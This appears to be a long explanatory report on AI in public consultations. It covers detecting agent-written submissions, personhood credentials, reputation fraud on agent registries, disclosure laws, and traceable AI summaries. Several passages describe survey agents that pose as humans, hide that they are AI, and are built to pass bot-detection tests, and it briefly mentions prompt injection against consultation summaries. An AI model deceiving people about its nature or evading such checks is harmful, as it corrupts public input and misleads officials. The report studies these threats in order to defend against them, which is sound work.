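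Software can also help officials notice a flood by comparing all the responses, which no analyst could do by hand, and looking for unusual similarities in structure, timing and argument. It can also find the one letter in 100,000 that mentions a problem nobody else has seen. For that, officials would have to ask for a list of distinct arguments, linked to the original letters, before asking how often each theme appears. In the small shops example, the 500 extra letters would then add to the list only if they contained a new argument, which officials could check on its merits, whoever had sent it.

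## Deciding who may take part: identity, disclosure and detection

Organisers who only want a list of arguments can accept responses from anyone, including software, but those who want to report that 60% of respondents support a plan need to know that each response came from a different person. Organisers can look for machine-written responses, check identities, invite people by lottery, or require respondents to say when they have used AI.

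| Safeguard | What it stops | What it costs honest people | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection software | Crude scripts and careless agents | False alarms remove some real responses | Operators test their agents against it |
| Email or phone check | Casual repeat responses | A little time and privacy | Addresses and numbers are easy to get in bulk |
| Identity document | Most invented people | Privacy, and access for people without documents | Bought images, lent accounts |
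| Personhood credential | One person opening many accounts | Enrolment, and trust in the issuer | Lent or sold credentials |
| Invitation by lottery | Campaigns that send volunteers | Nearly everyone is left out | Few of those invited accept |
| Duty to disclose AI | Unlabelled AI text from people who follow rules | Readers may discount labelled text | Covert operators ignore it |

### What a detector removes

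Suppose a consultation receives 10,000 submissions, of which 500 (5%) are automated. A detector catches 95% of the automated ones and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It removes 475 automated submissions and 190 from people, so 29% of the removed submissions are from people. If only 100 submissions were automated, it would remove 95 of those and 198 from people. With these error rates, most of the removed submissions are from people whenever less than about 2% of all submissions are automated.

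An organiser who knows the error rates can still estimate how much of the total is automated:

share automated = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Here the detector flags 665 of 10,000, and (0.0665 − 0.02) / (0.95 − 0.02) gives 5%. The formula corrects the total but does not identify which flagged people are real.

Detectors that read only the text can do far worse than the one in this example. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) tested detectors on answers that people wrote to three surveys before 2020 and on answers that language models generated for the same surveys. Existing detectors were fairly good at spotting answers that a model wrote from the question alone. In the hardest test, each agent worked from a profile of one real respondent, including that person's writing habits, and chose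 which questions to skip. At a 5% false alarm rate, the best existing detectors caught 12.0% of these agents. The paper's own method caught 27.7% by comparing all of a respondent's answers and looking for signs such as suspiciously even lengths. Most agents may be easier to catch than these, because an operator would rarely have a real person's answers to copy. But in a consultation with a single text box, such a method would have no other answers from the same respondent to compare.

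Detection works much better when software can watch how someone fills in a form. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried 12 tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person. The five best were a check of typing patterns, a task that machines do suspiciously well, two hidden instructions that only software would read, and reCAPTCHA, which scores visitors for signs of automation. Together they flagged every commercial agent given simple instructions and 2.4% of the people.

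Applied to the 10,000 submissions, these results would give:

| Detector | Automated submissions removed (of 500) | People's submissions removed (of 9,500) | Share of removals that are people's |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 475 | 190 | 29% |
| Zhang and colleagues' five tests, simple agents | 500 | 228 | 31% |
| Wang and colleagues' method, agents copying a person | 139 | 475 | 77% |
| Best existing text detectors, same agents | 60 | 475 | 89% |

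The five tests would probably do worse in a consultation than in a paid survey. People often draft a long response elsewhere and paste it in, and an agency that accepts letters by email can't examine how they were typed. A determined operator can also design an agent to pass the tests. Zhang and colleagues asked one expert with full knowledge of the tests to build such an agent, and the tests never detected it, although the expert did not try to evade reCAPTCHA. The agent took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 per survey. Someone earning $1 a survey would lose money at that rate, but a company with a regulation at stake might still find it worthwhile. At that price, 670 responses, about the margin on one question in the British vaping consultation, would cost roughly $4,200.

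In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) ran nine agents through a survey 40 times each. Every agent failed at least one check, but no single check detected all nine. Three of the agents ran on the researchers' own computer, with no cost per survey beyond electricity. Free-text answers set the agents apart from people more clearly than timing or ratings did. This is compatible with the poor results for text detectors, because the researchers compared each agent's average answer with the average human answer, and two groups can differ clearly on average while single answers remain hard to classify.

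Organisers can measure a detector's false alarms by running it on responses they received before 2022, when hardly anyone had access to a language model. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) did this with survey answers. GPT-3.5 flagged about 6% of them as AI-written, while the newer GPT-4 and GPT-4o flagged more than 40%. A department with old consultations on file could repeat the test in an afternoon, and should do so before deleting any responses. Asking the sender of a flagged response to confirm it is much fairer than removing it.

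Text detectors cannot detect agents that only vote or tick boxes, as on Polis. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar point about false accounts that only repost what real people have written, which are deceptive but contain no AI text to find.

### How many respondents are agents?

*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) started the current argument. Westwood built an agent that passed 99.8% of standard attention checks, according to *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (2026). Attention checks are questions used to catch careless respondents, for example by telling them which answer to select.

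Agents' ability to pass does not show that many are taking part. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies, and around 16% of 400 from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Prolific, one of the companies, funded the study and supplied the detector, which outside researchers can't examine. Zhang and colleagues, whose materials are public, flagged 6% of respondents on Prolific and 41% on a service that recruits through Mechanical Turk. Prolific's 6% was not significantly different from the 2.4% flagged among people tested in person. Both studies suggest that agents are still rare on the better-run panels.

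These figures are weak evidence about public consultations because the incentives differ. Survey panels pay people small sums and can refuse to pay for bad work, whereas someone who floods a consultation with submissions wants to influence the decision.

### Lotteries and verified accounts

A lottery makes it hard for a campaign to pack a panel, because nobody can join by signing up. Suppose a campaign controls 500 of a county's 100,000 adults. In an open consultation with 2,000 other respondents, it could supply 20% of the responses. On a panel of 100 people drawn at random, it would get half a seat on average.

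But people invited by lottery can decline. If all the campaign's supporters accept and only 5% of everyone else does, the campaign's share of those who accept rises from 0.5% to about 9%. If 30% of everyone else accepted, the share would be below 2%, so payment, childcare and repeated invitations are security measures as well as courtesies. A lottery also doesn't prevent an invited person from letting an agent answer written questions at home, though meeting in person makes that much harder.

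Tools open to everyone have to rely on accounts. Adler and colleagues argue that email addresses and phone numbers are not scarce enough to show that two accounts belong to different people. Checking a selfie against an identity document is stricter, but it reveals each user's identity to the platform, which only needs to know that they are one person. It also fails against operators who buy photographs of people holding up their passports.

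An account's history can be better evidence than a single check. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reply to Westwood* that an agent on a managed survey panel has to build a credible record over many surveys and avoid the patterns that reveal coordinated accounts. One of the five authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but the argument is sound for panels. Account history is less useful to a government, because most people respond to a consultation once and have no record to check.

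A verified identity doesn't mean that the person wrote the answers. Prolific advertises its participants as "100% human, ID-checked". In a pilot study with them, *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* found that 45% copied or pasted text, or tried to, on a page with an open question. Some may have been rearranging their own words, so this is an upper limit on AI use on that page. The person using an account may also not be the one who opened it. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes Facebook posts in which people buy and sell Mechanical Turk worker accounts.

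### One person, one account, no name

A personhood credential is meant to prove that an account belongs to a real person who has no other account on the same service, without revealing who that person is. Adler and colleagues set two requirements. Each issuer gives a person at most one credential, and nobody can trace or link what the person does with it, even if the issuer and the websites share their records. One way to build this works as follows:

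1. A person enrols with an issuer, such as a government office. The issuer checks that they are real and have not enrolled before. Their phone creates a secret number, and the issuer signs it digitally without seeing it.
2. When the person joins a consultation, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof. This is a mathematical proof that the phone holds a number signed by the issuer, and it reveals neither the number nor the signature.
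3. The phone also calculates a code from the secret number and the name of the consultation, and proves that it did so correctly.

code = f(secret number, name of consultation)

The function f always gives the same code for the same inputs, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the code to the secret number. If the person tries to open a second account in the same consultation, the phone produces the same code and the platform rejects the account. In another consultation the code is different, so nobody can connect a person's views on housing with their views on policing.

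Each issuer limits a person to one credential. Adler and colleagues want several issuers, so that no single body can shut someone out of the internet or abuse its records. If a platform accepts three issuers, however, a determined person can have three accounts. That is acceptable on a discussion forum, where the aim is to stop one operator from having thousands of accounts. In a vote it would give some people three ballots, so the organiser would have to accept a single issuer or tie the credentials to one electoral roll.

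Systems of this type already exist. Adler and colleagues cite British Columbia's Person Credential. EU countries are due to offer digital identity wallets with related privacy aims by the end of 2026. World, a company co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, scans people's irises to check that they have not enrolled before. This removes the need for a passport, but in 2024 Spain's data protection authority ordered the company to stop collecting scans in the country.

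### Lending an account to an agent

A credential proves that a person enrolled, but not who chose the answers afterwards. Someone can obtain a credential honestly, open an account and give the login to an agent. If people can do this without limit, Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear, similar to the services that already pay people a fraction of a cent to solve a CAPTCHA for a bot.

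They recommend that credentials expire and that issuers regularly check that the original holder still has them. A platform could also ask for a new proof before every vote. This would inconvenience people who lend their credentials to an agent, but it wouldn't stop those who tap "approve" on every request from the agent. The privacy rules make lending harder to spot, because the issuer can't see when 500 of its credentials are in use in the same consultation.

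The credential still makes it harder for an operator to run many accounts, because ten thousand accounts would require about ten thousand people, any of whom might talk to a journalist. It does nothing to stop cyborg propaganda, whose organisers have already recruited real people to post for them.

Lending a credential can also be legitimate. Adler and colleagues list one benefit of credentials as the ability to show that an AI assistant acts for a real person. A platform for AI delegates could admit one agent per credential, which would prevent a single user from sending fifty.

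### Why agents' reputations are easy to fake

A platform could instead judge agents by their record. The largest test of this idea is ERC-8004, a public registry launched on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026, which gives each agent an identity and lets anyone except the agent's operator review the agent. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined every registration and review on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. More than 170,000 agents had registered, but only 3% to 15%, depending on the blockchain, had a valid registration file that listed a working service.

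To find Sybil attacks, the researchers traced which account had first supplied each reviewer with money and grouped reviewers who shared a source:

| Blockchain | Reviewers flagged as Sybils | Rated agents with no reviews left after removing them | Median cost of a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 73.5% | 15.8% | $0.055 |
| BNB Smart Chain | 59.2% | 77.9% | $0.0042 |
| Base | 90.6% | 86.8% | $0.0027 |

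A shared source of money is not proof, because one source can fund unrelated people. But the largest groups also reused the same scores and wording across many agents, which independent reviewers would be unlikely to do.

The registry averages review scores, so false reviews can raise an agent's score. An agent with 10 reviews averaging 60 out of 100 needs 30 perfect reviews to reach 90, because (10 × 60 + 30 × 100) / 40 = 90. Posting those 30 reviews on Base would cost about eight cents. Using the median would help only if real reviewers outnumbered false ones, but false reviewers are apparently already the majority.

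A reputation system has to tell reviewers apart before it can count their reviews, and personhood credentials can't do this for agents that aren't tied to a person. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) explains that an agent has no body to enrol and that an operator can copy it at almost no cost. Xiong and colleagues recommend limiting the influence of each person or organisation behind the accounts, rather than of each account. A deliberation platform that follows this advice has to identify who is behind the agents, so the agents' own reputations add little.

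### Labels, bans and the law

Organisers can require labels on machine-written contributions or ban them. Community Notes does both, since AI writers may submit labelled notes but only people may rate them. Change My View bans undisclosed AI. A complete ban on AI text would also exclude people who use a model to translate or correct their spelling, and organisers couldn't enforce it with current detectors. A ban on agents casting votes is easier to defend, because a vote is supposed to record a person's choice, regardless of how well they write.

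The EU has chosen labels. Article 50 of its AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, and three of its duties matter for deliberation:

- Providers of AI systems that interact directly with people, including agents, must make sure people know they are dealing with AI unless it is obvious, as Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content* explains.
- Providers must mark generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can read. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026).
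- Organisations that use AI to publish text informing the public on matters of public interest must disclose it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). The European Commission has published guidelines, but DLA Piper (2026) notes that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means.

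These duties fit consultations badly. An agent that fills in a form is arguably not interacting with anyone. The Act doesn't treat people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes as deployers, so a resident who sends a machine-written letter has no duty to say so. An organised campaign may also escape the duty. *Puppets or partners?* (Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues, 2026) argues that light human editing could be enough for the exemption. The machine-readable marks could help officials count AI-written responses, but paraphrasing can remove them and people can run open models without them.

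California's bot law, in force since July 2019, prohibits using a bot to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote in an election. A clear disclosure removes the liability. Because the law is limited to sales and elections, it does not cover a bot's comments to an air quality board. It also defines a bot as an account whose posts are all, or nearly all, not the work of a person, which excludes a campaign whose supporters press "send" themselves.

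An organiser can go further than either law by asking participants whether they use AI, or asking them not to. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) suspected AI use in fewer than 10% of responses from one Prolific group, and in none from a second group that was asked not to use it. With 50 people in each group, the difference could be chance. On Mechanical Turk, where they suspected AI use in more than 80% of responses, they blocked copying and pasting, which reduced AI use but made the data worse. The commercial browser agents they tested often identified themselves as AI or refused to answer. Rilla and colleagues told their nine agents to pose as humans, and only one regularly admitted using AI. Asking therefore works on honest people and on agents that nobody has told to lie.

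If officials discount labelled responses, people who disclose honestly lose influence to those who don't. Asking people to also name the campaign and its tool would give officials more information, but it too relies on people being honest. Kunst and colleagues would instead put the duty to disclose on the companies behind coordination apps by regulating them like political action committees, the registered groups that fund American campaigns.

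### How much proof to ask for

Defenders of anonymity argue that some people will only speak if nobody can identify them, such as a tenant with a complaint about the council that owns the building. Identity checks also exclude people without documents or a recent phone. Kunst and colleagues warn that requiring proof that a person typed every word would burden non-native speakers and disabled people who rely on AI to write. Equality is also an argument for identity checks, because an operator with a thousand accounts reduces everyone else's influence on the result.

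Personhood credentials reduce the conflict between verification and anonymity, but requiring them still excludes people who can't get one. If 5% of residents can't get a credential and 1% of responses would otherwise be false, the requirement excludes more real people than false ones. The false responses may still distort the result more if they all favour the same position while the excluded residents disagree with each other. An organiser should therefore estimate how much each error could change the result. They should also offer in-person enrolment at a library or town hall to reduce the number of people excluded.

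For a low-stakes survey, such as one on park bench design, an email check and a question about AI use are enough. The organiser can calculate the result with and without suspicious responses and investigate further only if the result changes. Zhang and colleagues tried this with a question about the ethics of using AI to complete surveys. Mechanical Turk participants rated the practice far more acceptable than people tested in person did, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers removed the flagged responses.

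An open consultation on a law could accept anonymous arguments from anyone but publish percentages that count only participants who had proved they were separate people. Officials would still receive a tenant's anonymous complaint, and a thousand false accounts would not change the percentages.

A binding decision needs an electoral roll, or a lottery drawn from one, and a check that each person acts only once. Even a perfect credential could be lent to someone else, and when people are voting, that amounts to selling a vote. Polling stations prevent this with a private booth, where a buyer can't see how the seller voted. Online, a buyer who controls the seller's phone can have an agent cast the vote and be certain how it was cast. For decisions that people would pay to influence, a polling station or an in-person meeting is still safer.

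## What makes an AI-assisted process legitimate

A process is legitimate if people have good reason to accept its outcome, even if they wanted a different one. Their reasons can include fair input, a process they can follow and contest, and a result that responds to what they said. A polling booth protects each voter's choice, but it can't make the question fair or require a council to consider the answer.

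### Three grounds of legitimacy

Input is fair if everyone affected has a realistic chance to take part and counts equally. Identity checks help ensure that people count equally, but people also need to understand the question. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (Sharoff, 2026) describes iDem, an EU-funded project that uses language models to simplify official texts for people with intellectual disabilities, older people and migrants. The project found that 92% to 96% of the sentences it examined in European Parliament and United Nations documents needed simplifying. In one example, the model explains "life expectancy at birth" in everyday words and rounds 76.8 years to 77. That rounding is harmless, but a similar change to a budget figure could alter what people think they are voting on, so an official should compare the simplified text with the original.

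People can follow and contest a process if they can find out how it turned their contributions into a result and can get mistakes corrected. A city could recruit a perfect random sample and still fail to meet this standard if it published a summary that nobody could check.

A result is responsive if the authority considers what people said and explains what it did in response, even when it decides against them. Ordinary consultations are already weak in this respect. In the 2023 survey that the OECD cites, just over a third of people thought their government would change a policy that most of the public opposed. The Bertelsmann Stiftung (2026) reports that 69% of people who feel they have a say in government decisions have high trust in their government, compared with 22% of those who feel they have none. But people who trust a government may also be more likely to believe that it listens,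 so this doesn't prove that listening creates trust.

### Why acceptance is not enough

Political scientists call the losing side's willingness to accept a decision "losers' consent". *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could increase it. In the experiment, 181 Americans voted on three proposals about work, such as a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour. About half had earlier given a 45-minute spoken interview to an AI about their lives and opinions. About half also saw a map of the interviewees, arranged by how much a model predicted they would support the proposal, and could listen to recordings of them describing their experiences. Everyone then learned that the decision had gone against them.

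People who saw the map trusted the decisions more (by 0.71 standard deviations) and understood them better (by 0.77). Their views on the policies did not change. The interview made people feel more heard, but it shrank the map's effect on trust to about 0.18, possibly because people who had invested more in the process were more disappointed to lose. The comparison group saw only the proposals and the outcomes, so a simple page of arguments might have worked as well as the map.

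The decisions were also fictitious. Fulay and colleagues had fixed each outcome in advance, and chose which interviewees to display so that their average predicted support matched it. That was a sensible way to study how people react to losing, but trust rose in a process whose result the participants could not have changed. A dishonest organiser could use the same display to gain trust. People can also reject a fair process because they dislike software. Surveys of acceptance can reveal faults and predict who will take part, but somebody still has to inspect the process itself.

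### Who stays away

Some people lose interest in a deliberation when they hear that AI is involved, before they have judged how the process works. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, measured this among 1,850 adults from an online panel, with quotas to match the German population. Each person read short descriptions of six tasks in an online deliberation, such as summarising contributions or checking facts, drawn at random from a set of twelve. The descriptions randomly assigned three tasks to AI and three to human moderators. After each description, respondents said how interested they would be in joining such a session and how good they expected the deliberation to be.

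Respondents were less willing to take part with AI than with human moderators (40.0% against 47.4%), and fewer expected good deliberation (47.5% against 56.9%). They were especially wary of using AI to summarise and structure arguments, which researchers consider its most promising uses, but rated it about the same as people for fact-checking. Among the 761 respondents who had rejected at least one AI session, 45% gave distrust or fear of AI as a reason and 13% said they preferred dealing with people.

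The reluctance came mainly from people who saw large risks or few benefits in AI. It was small or absent among people who saw benefits and few risks, or who thought AI could have human traits such as a sense of humour. General attitudes to technology made no difference. An organiser who balances a panel by age and education could still end up with too few AI sceptics. Suppose half of those invited are sceptics, and 30% of them accept compared with 48% of everyone else. Sceptics would then make up only 38% of the panel, which would matter most if the panel was discussing AI. Asking people about their attitude to AI when they sign up would let the organiser correct the balance.

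In the Habermas Machine experiments, by contrast, participants tended to prefer the machine's statements to a human mediator's. Those participants had already agreed to take part and were judging actual text, while the Germans were judging an idea. Both results can be true, since a process can produce statements that its participants like and still discourage other people from joining. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch accept that direct experience might make people more favourable. Their survey also measured stated interest, not attendance, and compared AI with human moderators, whom many cities could not afford.

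### Attitudes in other countries

British participants were more positive about a specific tool after discussing it. Nesta's *How does the public feel about AI analysing UK government consultation responses?* reports on 18 small-group sessions with 144 people about Consult, the government's tool for sorting responses. At the end, 60% felt positive about its use and 18% felt negative. Only 42% were comfortable with the level of risk, and more than three-quarters remained concerned that someone might manipulate the model, even after hearing about the developers' safeguards. When asked to choose up to three safety measures, 85% included human oversight.

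Participants had reasons to welcome Consult. It does one narrow job under officials' supervision, and 43% of participants were dissatisfied with the existing consultation process. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, ran the sessions with the government team that built the tool. No comparison group discussed human analysts, so the results don't show whether people would have preferred them.

Supervision mattered in other studies too. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a 2020 German experiment in which people considered decisions in public administration less legitimate when AI made them than when humans did. They were more accepting when AI supported officials, but consistently rejected fully automated decisions. In a 2024 survey in Portugal, transparency and strong regulation were the most important sources of trust.

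Results from one country may not hold in another. *AI as a deliberative partner fosters intercultural empathy for Americans* (Villanueva, Bobinac and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in which talking to an AI raised empathy for people from the other culture among Americans but not among Latin Americans. Nobody appears to have repeated Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's experiment outside Germany. *How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes* (Jäske, Kulha and colleagues) describes an experiment set up in Finland in spring 2026 with about 400 university students. It varied whether participants used AI to learn about the topic and whether AI helped to combine their views. This design can measure how AI affects participants' trust, but not how many people stay away.

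### Power over the prompt, the model and the rule

Oleart and Palomo Hernández argue that AI projects depoliticise deliberation by turning conflicts between groups with different interests into technical problems of scale, speed and moderation. This objection applies even when approval ratings are high. People take part as separate individuals, while parties, trade unions and social movements have no role. Tenants who each submit an opinion about rents may get an excellent summary, but a tenants' union can keep pressing their demands after the consultation closes. A few large companies also own most of the technology.

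Whoever writes the prompt, picks the model and sets the aggregation rule also has a lot of control over the result. In the voting-age example, the same five rankings produced different winners under two ordinary voting rules, and neither rule is neutral. Palomo Hernández examines the ideas about democracy built into the Habermas Machine, which are a broader problem than its pursuit of consensus.

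Defenders can reply that people make hidden choices too. A facilitator decides whose remark to write on the flipchart, and an official decides which letters to quote. Polis moderators reject many statements without telling the people who wrote them. Software even has an advantage, because a critic who has the prompt, the responses and the same version of the model can rerun the analysis with one thing changed, which nobody can do with a facilitator.

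This is a good reply to the charge that AI introduces hidden choices, if organisers publish what critics need. But one tool can repeat the same mistake in hundreds of consultations, whereas different officials tend to make different mistakes. Many public bodies also can't examine a supplier's system themselves. Weinberg argues that democratic institutions currently lack the capacity to govern AI-assisted deliberation well. Publishing a prompt also doesn't give a union any power. To address that part of the objection, an organiser could invite unions, businesses and campaign groups to help frame the question and respond to the draft result under their own names.

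### Canada's summary of views on AI

Canada's October 2025 consultation on a national AI strategy shows the problem with a summary that people can't check. The government used AI to analyse more than 11,000 submissions. Its report states that respondents "strongly emphasized" the need for AI talent, but BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* points out that readers can't tell who held this view or how many did. According to BetaKit's *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start*, the ministry said that human reviewers had validated the analysis and that some of the report's text came directly from the software. The government published its expert advisers' 32 papers but not the public's responses (Geist, 2026), so readers could check only the summary of the experts' advice against the originals.

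*Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation* (Mahajan, 2026) later audited the summaries of two topics, using 5,253 records. Software measured how close each submission was in meaning to the sentences of the summary. The first version of the paper reported that the official summaries covered the submissions less well than a baseline of randomly chosen participants. A later version compared the summaries with random text of exactly the same length. The official summaries did better on average, but whether the difference was significant depended on the software used to compare meanings.

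The average therefore doesn't support the claim that the summaries were worse than random. But the later version still found low coverage of particular views, especially criticism of educational technology and distrust of technology and its oversight. Lack of space doesn't explain the low coverage, because excerpts chosen to cover more of the submissions did better at the same length. If Canadians resemble the Germans in Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's survey, AI sceptics may have been under-represented twice, first among the respondents and then in the summary. The software that measures coverage compares meanings, so it might count praise for AI in schools as covering a criticism of it.

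### A city consultation, step by step

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation* contains the most detailed proposal for making an AI-assisted summary traceable and open to challenge. In Zaghouani's design, software maps opinions and drafts statements, while people settle disputes and decide whether to accept the result. The paper reports no trial of the design.

Suppose a city asks residents whether to close its market square to cars at weekends, and 1,200 respond. 780 are in favour, 300 are against and 120 are unsure. Among the opponents, 36 say they can't walk far and could no longer reach the pharmacy on the square.

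Before the consultation opens, the city publishes the question, the model and its version, the rule for turning responses into a statement, and what the council will decide afterwards. It should also publish the prompt, but doing so before submissions close would help anyone planning a prompt injection to test it in advance. The city could instead give a copy to an outside auditor at the start and publish it once submissions have closed.

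The model then drafts a statement, and the city links every sentence to the responses it is based on. One sentence might be "Most respondents support the closure if deliveries can continue." Zaghouani's method splits each sentence into clauses and scores how closely each response matches each clause. It then removes the best-matching responses and has the model write the clause again. If the clause changes, those responses probably influenced it. When 400 people make the same point, removing one response will rarely change anything, so the test should remove whole groups. It also needs several runs, because a model's wording can vary even with the same input.

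Residents can use these links to see which sentences their responses influenced. The links don't show what the statement leaves out, so the city also lists the responses that match no sentence, which might include the 36. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026), which proposes a "participation ledger" for AI governance, adds that such records must remain intact when data passes between public bodies and suppliers. The city must also protect privacy. A response that describes an illness can identify its writer even without a name, and people may be less frank if they expect neighbours to read their responses.

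To protect minority positions, the city commits in advance to including any objection that at least 20 people raise and stating how many raised it. It also commits to including any objection about a legal right, however few people raise it. Under these rules, the pharmacy problem gets its own sentence. Zaghouani instead suggests flagging any group whose closest match in the draft has a similarity score below 0.7. In the paper's imagined transport deliberation, 12 of 200 participants want wheelchair-accessible vehicles, but the closest match in the draft is "inclusive design", which scores 0.52. Zaghouani says organisers should check the 0.7 threshold against human judgement. A fixed number of people is a cruder test, but residents can verify it more easily.

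Zaghouani would let participants who think the draft misrepresents them challenge it up to three times per round, with more challenges for under-represented groups. The software would offer two or three new wordings, and a human facilitator would handle unresolved disputes. The paper estimates four hours of facilitators' time for 5,000 participants. If only 2% of participants submitted one challenge each, and facilitators had to handle them all, they would have less than two and a half minutes per challenge, so the city should plan for more facilitator time.

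The proposal also lets a share of participants, such as 20%, force reconsideration of a whole statement. The 12 people in the transport example are only 6% of their group, and the 36 in the city are 3%, so they need a right of appeal that doesn't depend on numbers. Even if only one person complains, an official should compare the disputed sentence with the original responses and correct any error.

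Next, the participants ratify the statement. Zaghouani recommends having a random subset review it, then holding a vote of the whole group with a minimum turnout. The city should ask participants whether the statement fairly describes what people said, because asking whether they agree with it would favor vague statements.

A minimum turnout can let opponents defeat a statement by not voting. Suppose the minimum is 600, and 350 people want to approve the statement while 260 want to reject it. It passes if they all vote, but if the 260 don't vote, turnout is only 350 and it fails. The city can avoid this by requiring at least 300 approvals and more approvals than rejections, so that nobody gains by not voting. It should also report the votes of supporters and opponents of the closure separately. Otherwise the 780 supporters could outvote the 300 opponents on whether the statement described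 the opponents fairly. If most opponents reject the statement, the city could publish their own account beside it.

Finally, the council replies in public by a date it announced at the start. It might close the square but keep eight parking bays for disabled people near the pharmacy, and refuse an exemption for Sunday deliveries because that would bring back most of the traffic. The council can decide against the majority, since 1,200 volunteers may not represent the city, but it has to give a reason for each decision. Zaghouani considers such a system inappropriate where participants have no real influence over the outcome.

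### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

Researchers have tested parts of this procedure, mostly in other settings.

| Safeguard | Closest evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Published question, model and rule | More than half of Nesta's participants considered clear records important | Whether publication leads to fewer errors |
| Links to sources | Hearing other people's experiences raised trust in Fulay and colleagues' experiment | Whether the links are accurate and people use them |
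| Minority positions | Critiques increased the minority's weight in Habermas Machine statements | Whether groups accept a compulsory minority sentence |
| Appeals | Only 8 of 91 Habermolt users revised an agent's opinion | Whether deadlines and human review increase use |
| Ratification | Small groups ranked and chose Habermas Machine statements | How a vote works with hundreds of people |
| Public response | People who feel they have a say report more trust | Whether a published reply raises trust |

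Zaghouani proposes an experiment that would fill several of these gaps. It would compare human facilitation, AI mediation without sources or a veto, the full system, the full system without the display of sources, and the full system without appeals. It would involve about 750 participants and cost an estimated $11,000 to $15,000. Human raters would judge how fairly each statement represented people, because language models are unreliable judges of this. The paper leaves open whether showing sources would raise or lower trust.

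The plan is to recruit paid participants from a crowdsourcing site, who may have little at stake. A city that ran the same comparison on a real decision could also record how many people declined each kind of invitation, and whether those on the losing side returned for the next deliberation.
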